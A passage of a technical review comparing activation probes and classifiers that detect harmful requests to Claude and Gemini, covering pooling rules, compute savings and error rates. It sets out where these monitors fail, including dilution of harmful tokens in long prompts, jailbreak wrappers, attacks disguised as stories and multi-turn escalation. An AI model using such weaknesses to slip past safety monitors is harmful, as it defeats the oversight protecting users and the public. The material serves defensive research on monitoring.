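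Training now barely penalizes the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful conversation. It heavily penalizes a single high score in a harmless conversation, which makes sense because one false alarm is enough to interrupt the reply.

The researchers tested the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to obtain harmful information. They set every detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. Changing the training objective and adding smoothing each reduced the number of harmful replies the probe missed, and doing both reduced it further. Reading all layers also worked better than reading fewer, and the probe that read them all missed about 1.4% of harmful replies. The score was a weighted sum in every version, so these gains came from the training objective, the smoothing and the input.

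With the new weights, the linear probe loses one of its advantages, because its training problem is no longer convex. In a harmful conversation with two positions, for example, scores of 5 and −5 give a penalty of about 0.007, and so do scores of −5 and 5. Halfway between these two pairs, both scores are 0 and the penalty is 0.69. In a convex problem, the penalty halfway could not be higher than at both ends. Training from different starting parameters could therefore produce different probes, as with an MLP.

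*SingProbe Technical Report* (Ant Group's Sing Team, 2026) also objects that the highest scores early in training are largely accidental, and that the weighting can amplify these errors. Its method weights all tokens equally until the scores differ enough to be informative.

Anthropic's probe missed slightly more harmful replies than the Haiku-based classifier, but fewer than a classifier about a third that size. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier worked better than using either alone. The probe agreed less with the Haiku-based classifier than the smaller classifier did, which suggests that the probe and the Haiku-based classifier detect different signs of harm. The researchers chose the best weights for the average on the test data, so the result may be slightly optimistic, but equal weights did almost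 as well.

They then ran the finished system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The table compares it with earlier versions.

| System | Compute, relative to the first row | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
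| Linear probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold cut in compute, compares the last row with the second. The refusal rate of 0.05% is far below the 0.38% Anthropic reported for its first system of this kind, but higher than the rates in the two rows above it. Even if every refusal was a mistake, the system wrongly refused only one request in 2,000. The paper does not report how many of the refused requests were harmful.

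The probe reduced compute about eightfold, and the rest of the reduction came from the earlier move to a cascade and from updated classifiers that use less compute. The cascade formula reproduces the eightfold figure. In the cascade of two classifiers, the first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055, which is about an eighth of the earlier figure. If the probe had also passed on 10%, the reduction would have been just over fourfold. Escalating fewer conversations cut the remaining compute roughly in half.

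Other companies have built similar systems. The Sing Team has released probes for 29 openly available language models, and these probes add less than 0.5% to the cost of serving the models. The team also names Alibaba's Kelp (or PlugGuard) as a similar system. Kramár and colleagues estimate that Gemini's probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

Neither Anthropic study tested an MLP as the first stage. If the second stage were the size of Gemma 3 4B, an MLP on one layer of Gemma 3 27B would offset its extra operations by escalating one fewer conversation in about 2,900. At Anthropic's escalation rate, that means escalating 159 of those conversations instead of 160.

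A probe needs more compute if it reads every layer, as the one tested on Claude Sonnet 4 did. With the dimensions that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues assume for Gemma, an MLP with 257 hidden units would need about 48 million multiply-adds per token, or 1.2% of what the 4B classifier needs. To offset that compute, it would have to lower the escalation rate from 5.5% to about 4.3%. With 16 hidden units, a reduction to 5.4% would be enough.

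## Long and multi-turn prompts: how token scores are combined

Suppose a linear probe gives each harmful token a score of 8 and every other token −2, and flags any prompt whose average score is above 0. A 20-token prompt with ten harmful tokens averages 3, so the probe flags it. If the same ten tokens are in a 100,000-token prompt, the other tokens lower the average to −1.999, an effect called dilution. The probe doesn't flag this prompt, because its score is almost the same as the −2 it would get with no harmful tokens.

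The highest token score is 8 in both prompts, so a probe that keeps the maximum catches both. But a single high score on a harmless token is then enough to cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in 50,000 scores above the threshold of 0, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is 0.2% for a harmless prompt of 100 tokens and 86% for one of 100,000 tokens. To reduce the 86% to 1%, the developer would have to raise the threshold until only one harmless token in ten million exceeded it.

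Dilution doesn't always get a harmful prompt past a detector that averages token scores. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested this attack by adding harmless sentences to harmful prompts. The mean score fell towards the average score of the added sentences and levelled off there, but this was still above a threshold set on harmless prompts, so the detector flagged every prompt tested. An attacker would need filler that scores below the threshold, as in the example above. Weighting each token by its own score removed the effect of the filler.

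Length also matters in hallucination detection, the task of finding false statements in a model's answers. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), maximum pooling beat mean pooling on one model by 8.1 points of AUROC when answers were limited to 256 tokens, and by 12.1 points when the limit was 1,024.

### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They list 3,175 training examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. The tests were much more varied:

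- Long prompts surround a request with code from public repositories. The harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens.
- Multi-turn attacks start innocently and become malicious over several turns. Matching harmless chats discuss security without ever becoming malicious.
- Jailbreaks apply known tricks to short attacks, and a further set hides attacks in stories written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- Short harmless prompts include ordinary coding requests and security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

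The nonlinear probes first pass each token's activation through a small neural network with layers 100 units wide. Call the result for token *j* yⱼ. The probe then has several heads, each with a learned vector *v* that scores the token. Some heads also have a vector *q* that sets the token's weight. For one head, the three pooling rules are:

attention = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ), over all tokens

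MultiMax = the highest v·yⱼ of any token

rolling means = the highest value of the attention formula over any ten consecutive tokens

Attention and MultiMax probes sum the outputs of their heads. The rolling-means probe combines attention with the moving windows that McKenzie and colleagues used, and has ten heads by default.

The attention formula explains why a probe trained on short prompts can fail on long ones. Suppose a prompt contains ten harmful tokens, and q·y has one value for all of them and a lower value for all the other tokens. In a 100-token prompt, the harmful tokens get half the total weight if the two values differ by 2.2. In a 100,000-token prompt, the difference must be 9.2, because the harmless tokens' weights add up. Training on short prompts does little to make the probe learn such a large difference.

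Rolling means avoid this problem because each window holds only ten tokens, however long the prompt is. Like Anthropic's sliding windows, they are also less sensitive to stray scores than a plain maximum.

Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. They also set the thresholds on the validation data, which contained only short prompts. Their error measure is a weighted average of the error rates that gives the most weight to false flags on ordinary traffic. The table gives percentages from the main results.

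| Detector | Jailbreaks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security chats flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 70.48 | 99.13 | 0.5 | 8.20 | 6.18 |
| Linear, moving average | 2.95 | 1.73 | 13.55 | 75.41 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 2.40 | 87.88 | 0.0 | 3.28 | 3.53 |
| Trained with attention, used with MultiMax | 0.8 | 0.0 | 43.97 | 70.49 | 21.93 |
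| MultiMax in training and use | 5.17 | 0.4 | 7.76 | 3.28 | 5.35 |
| Rolling means (selected probe) | 2.41 | 3.03 | 1.23 | 11.48 | 2.64 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 3.33 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 4.92 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.74 | 6.06 | 0.7 | 19.67 | 2.04 |

As in Anthropic's earlier study, the two linear probes differ only in how they combine token scores, with one using the mean and the other a moving average. Of 231 long attacks, the mean probe misses 229 and the moving-average probe misses four. The mean probe also misses 70% of jailbreaks, compared with 3% for the moving-average probe, although both flag about 1% of short ordinary prompts. Many jailbreaks add text around the request, which may lower the mean score in the same way as a long prompt does.

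The moving average also causes many more false alarms, flagging 46 of the 61 harmless security chats. Replacing attention with MultiMax after training has a similar effect, as the probe then catches every long attack but flags 44% of long harmless prompts and 70% of the security chats. Adding hidden layers therefore doesn't remove the trade-off between diluting the scores of harmful tokens and reacting to stray high scores.

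### Training with the same pooling rule

Using MultiMax in training as well reduces false flags on the security chats from 70% to 3%, and on long harmless prompts from 44% to 8%. Training with a maximum penalises the highest-scoring token in each harmless prompt, whereas training with an average can leave a few high scores in place if low scores on other tokens offset them.

A smaller experiment on other concepts had a similar result. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted linear directions to the last token, then scored every token with them and kept the maximum. This lowered AUROC in all six cases, by up to 0.10. The paper did not test directions trained on all the tokens, so the drop reflects a mismatch between training and use and is not evidence against taking the maximum in general.

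Even matched training did not make MultiMax reliable on long prompts. With 20 heads instead of the default number, the probe flagged 82% of long harmless prompts and its weighted error rose to 38%. Each head adds its own maximum to the score, and each maximum tends to grow with prompt length, so a threshold set on short prompts tends to be too low for long ones.

The same problem may explain many of the moving average's false alarms. An appendix repeats the evaluation with less weight on missed attacks, which favours higher thresholds. In that evaluation, the linear probe with a moving average flags 4.19% of long harmless prompts instead of 13.55%, and still misses only 4.76% of long attacks. But it flags 67% of the harmless security chats, so a higher threshold removes only some of the false alarms.

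The choice of seed mattered less than the choice of probe. Picking the best seed on validation data lowered the weighted error by a mean of 0.8 points and a median of 0.3, while the gap between the typical mean-pooled linear probe and the best design was 3.9 points. The attention probe is an exception, because its best seed on the test data had an error of 1.8%, about half that of the seed Kramár and colleagues selected. They could not have identified the better seed by validating on short prompts. Long attacks contribute about 1.5 points to the selected seed's error, so the better seed probably caught many more of them.

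### Where the results are weaker than the claims

In the paper's results table, a rolling-means probe that uses MultiMax after training has an error of 2.50%, which is higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) but lower than the cheaper Flash-Lite (3.71%). This contradicts the paper's text, which says the probe outperforms all the language models. The results fit better with the paper's more cautious statement that the best probes are comparable to Flash and Pro at a fraction of the cost.

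In the table, the attention probe trained on short prompts flags no long harmless prompts and misses 88% of long attacks, so its problem is dilution. This conflicts with the text, where attention is also criticised for flagging too many long prompts.

The weighted error is uncertain. The paper gives weights of 50 for false flags on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false flags on harmless security questions and chats, but the published errors fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With the stated weights, the mean-pooled linear probe would have an error of about 12.3% and the moving average about 8.5%, reversing their published order. The selected probe would have 4.2% and Flash 3.1%. The individual error rates depend on the weights only through the choice of seed and threshold, so they are better evidence about pooling.

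The results tables omit an MLP probe with mean pooling, which is the most important gap for comparing linear and nonlinear probes. The introduction describes this probe as a baseline that MultiMax improves on, and the paper gives its formula. There is also no linear probe trained with rolling means. Both probes would be needed to measure how much the hidden layers contribute.

The linear baseline may also have been poorly trained. In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on Gemma 2 9B, using some of the yes-or-no tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected, with training and test data from the same source. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.951 for the earlier logistic regression. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. If the cyberattack experiments used similar settings,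 a better-trained linear probe might have done better in them. Poor training cannot explain the failure on long attacks, however, because the moving average caught nearly all of them with the same kind of linear probe.

On these open datasets, the attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983 and a MultiMax version had 0.979, so taking the maximum gave no advantage without a shift to longer text. The attention probe has learned pooling and hidden layers, and logistic regression has neither, so the attention probe's lead can't be credited to pooling alone. The lead was largest on everyday moral judgements, and Kramár and colleagues suggest that the hidden layers may explain it.

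In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), an attention probe also did consistently worse than a matched linear probe with mean pooling when the paper's method was used to move monitors between models. The gap was largest on long replies in one set of transfer tests. The paper suggests that a small number of positive examples gives the attention probe too little training in finding the relevant tokens. The two probes did about equally well in ordinary probing of a single model.

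### Long training data, search and deferral

Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced the share of long attacks it missed from 88% to 1.3%, so the attention formula can handle long prompts if the training data include them. But training then took 22 times the computing resources. With activation vectors as long as Gemma's, a single prompt of 900,000 tokens would take up 9.7 gigabytes, and the full set did not fit in the memory of Google's accelerator chips. The rolling-means probe had nearly the same weighted error without any long training prompts (2.64%, against 2.38% for the attention probe trained on them).

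Running an attention probe takes far fewer computing resources than training one on long prompts. The system can update each head's average token by token, as it does for a linear probe, if it also stores the sum of the weights so far. Computation therefore grows linearly with the length of the text, while memory use stays constant. A rolling mean also requires storing the scores and weights of the last ten tokens.

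Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, to search for better probes. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at versions of MultiMax. The final design had an error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe's. But the search used some long prompts to rank the designs, so its results on long prompts are less independent.

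The best results came from a cascade of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a lower error than either detector alone. The cascade deferred about 8% of cases to Flash according to the paper's main figure, but about 3% according to an appendix describing the same setting. The confidence intervals are wide, and the improvement may be slightly overstated because the researchers swept the thresholds and plotted the results on test data.

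The system is still not secure against determined attackers. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks disguised as stories, and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

They nevertheless report that their findings informed the deployment of probes against misuse for cyberattacks in user-facing versions of Gemini. They don't say which probe Google deployed, what threshold it uses or how often it raises false alarms in production. The published experiments cover only prompts, not replies.

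### Looking for evidence in more than one place

In April 2026, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* proposed a training objective for probes that score a conversation as it unfolds. The objective is meant to stop a single technical term from triggering an alarm. The probe is linear and reads activations from every layer. It averages token scores over sliding windows of 16 tokens, the length that had worked best for Cunningham, Wei and colleagues. Training uses the average of the eight highest-scoring windows. In harmless conversations, a penalty also discourages large differences among the high-scoring windows.

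The top eight windows can all depend on the same token, because the windows overlap. If one token scores 30 and all the others −1, each of the 16 different 16-token windows containing it averages 0.94. In use, the probe also smooths the window scores with a slow moving average, which would lower the peak to 0.58, still above 0. The variance penalty therefore has to help discourage isolated spikes.

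The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on biological and chemical weapons. Scores are percentages, computed with the version of AUROC that Anthropic used for low false-positive rates.

| Training method | Token scorer | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling means with attention | MLP | 56.5 | 70.1 |
| Anthropic's sliding windows | Linear | 65.4 | 78.9 |
| Top eight windows | Linear | 78.8 | 81.0 |
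| Top eight windows and variance penalty | Linear | 82.2 | 81.7 |

On biology, changing the objective raised the linear probe's score by 16.8 points, of which 13.5 came from the top-eight rule. At a 1% false-positive rate, the paper reports a 35.55% gain in detection over strong streaming baselines. The 35.55% is probably also in percentage points, because the 16.8-point gain appears as "16.80%" in the same abstract.

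The linear probe's lead over the MLP-based one depends heavily on the test set. The biology score averages two sets. On the first, which mixes attacks with ordinary chats, the linear probe with the new objective scored 96.0% and the MLP-based probe 93.4%. On the second, an in-house collection of biology conversations, they scored 68.3% and 19.6%. With Gemma 2 9B, the MLP-based probe scored higher on the first set. On chemistry, the new objective's gain over sliding windows was 2.8 points on Llama, about the size of the variation between runs.

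The new probe also lost its advantage on shorter text. It trailed the best alternative by up to 1.4 points on a set of general high-stakes conversations, which average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the weapons conversations. On chemistry, reading the outputs of the language model's MLP layers instead of the residual stream raised the score by 6.6 to 12 points, more than the new objective did.

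### Combining the turns of a conversation

A developer can also apply a detector to each turn and flag the whole conversation if any turn exceeds the threshold. This maximum over turns has the same weakness as a maximum over tokens. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of harmless turns would flag 40% of harmless ten-turn conversations if its errors were independent.

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested this rule with two classifiers. One flagged every harmless conversation. The other flagged 51% of them when given only the current turn. When also given the user's earlier messages, it flagged 22% and missed 4.2% of attacks instead of 6.3%. The rule combined turns in the same way in both cases.

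*NeuroFilter* (2026) instead tracks how activations change from one turn to the next to detect gradual attempts to extract private information. Its premise is that a probe trained on single prompts doesn't transfer directly to conversations. The Gemini results support this, since the selected probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks but only 9% of short ones. That probe's training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, so we cannot tell whether a different pooling rule would have helped.

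### Pooling or nonlinearity?

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the formula that scores an activation and the rule that pools tokens as separate design choices. Most comparisons on long text change both. For example, the selected Gemini probe that beats the mean-pooled linear probe has hidden layers, learned token weights and a maximum over windows, all of which the linear probe lacks.

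The error rates in the appendix with higher thresholds can be used to roughly break down the selected probe's improvement over the mean-pooled linear probe. If we apply the weights that fit the main results, the error is 7.1% for the mean-pooled linear probe, 4.6% for the linear probe with a moving average, and 2.8% for the selected probe. Changing only the linear probe's pooling would then account for 2.5 of the 4.3 points. The remaining 1.8 points combine the effects of the hidden layers, better pooling, and training under the same rule used later. This breakdown is not a stable estimate, because the moving average has a higher error than the mean at the main thresholds.

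On long attacks, changing only the pooling takes a linear probe from catching almost none to catching almost all, while an attention probe with hidden layers still misses 88%. When pooling is held fixed, the probe's shape has a much smaller effect. Oldfield and colleagues' nonlinear probes beat the linear one by at most 1.54 F1 points on WildGuardMix, and adding a hidden layer to a last-token probe gave no protection against typos.

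For long inputs, published comparisons of "linear" and "nonlinear" probes mostly compare pooling methods and the training that goes with them. Hidden layers may still help, particularly by reducing false alarms on harmless security chats. To measure any such benefit, researchers would have to train a linear scorer and an MLP scorer with the same rolling windows, tune each separately, and set both thresholds on harmless prompts of realistic length.
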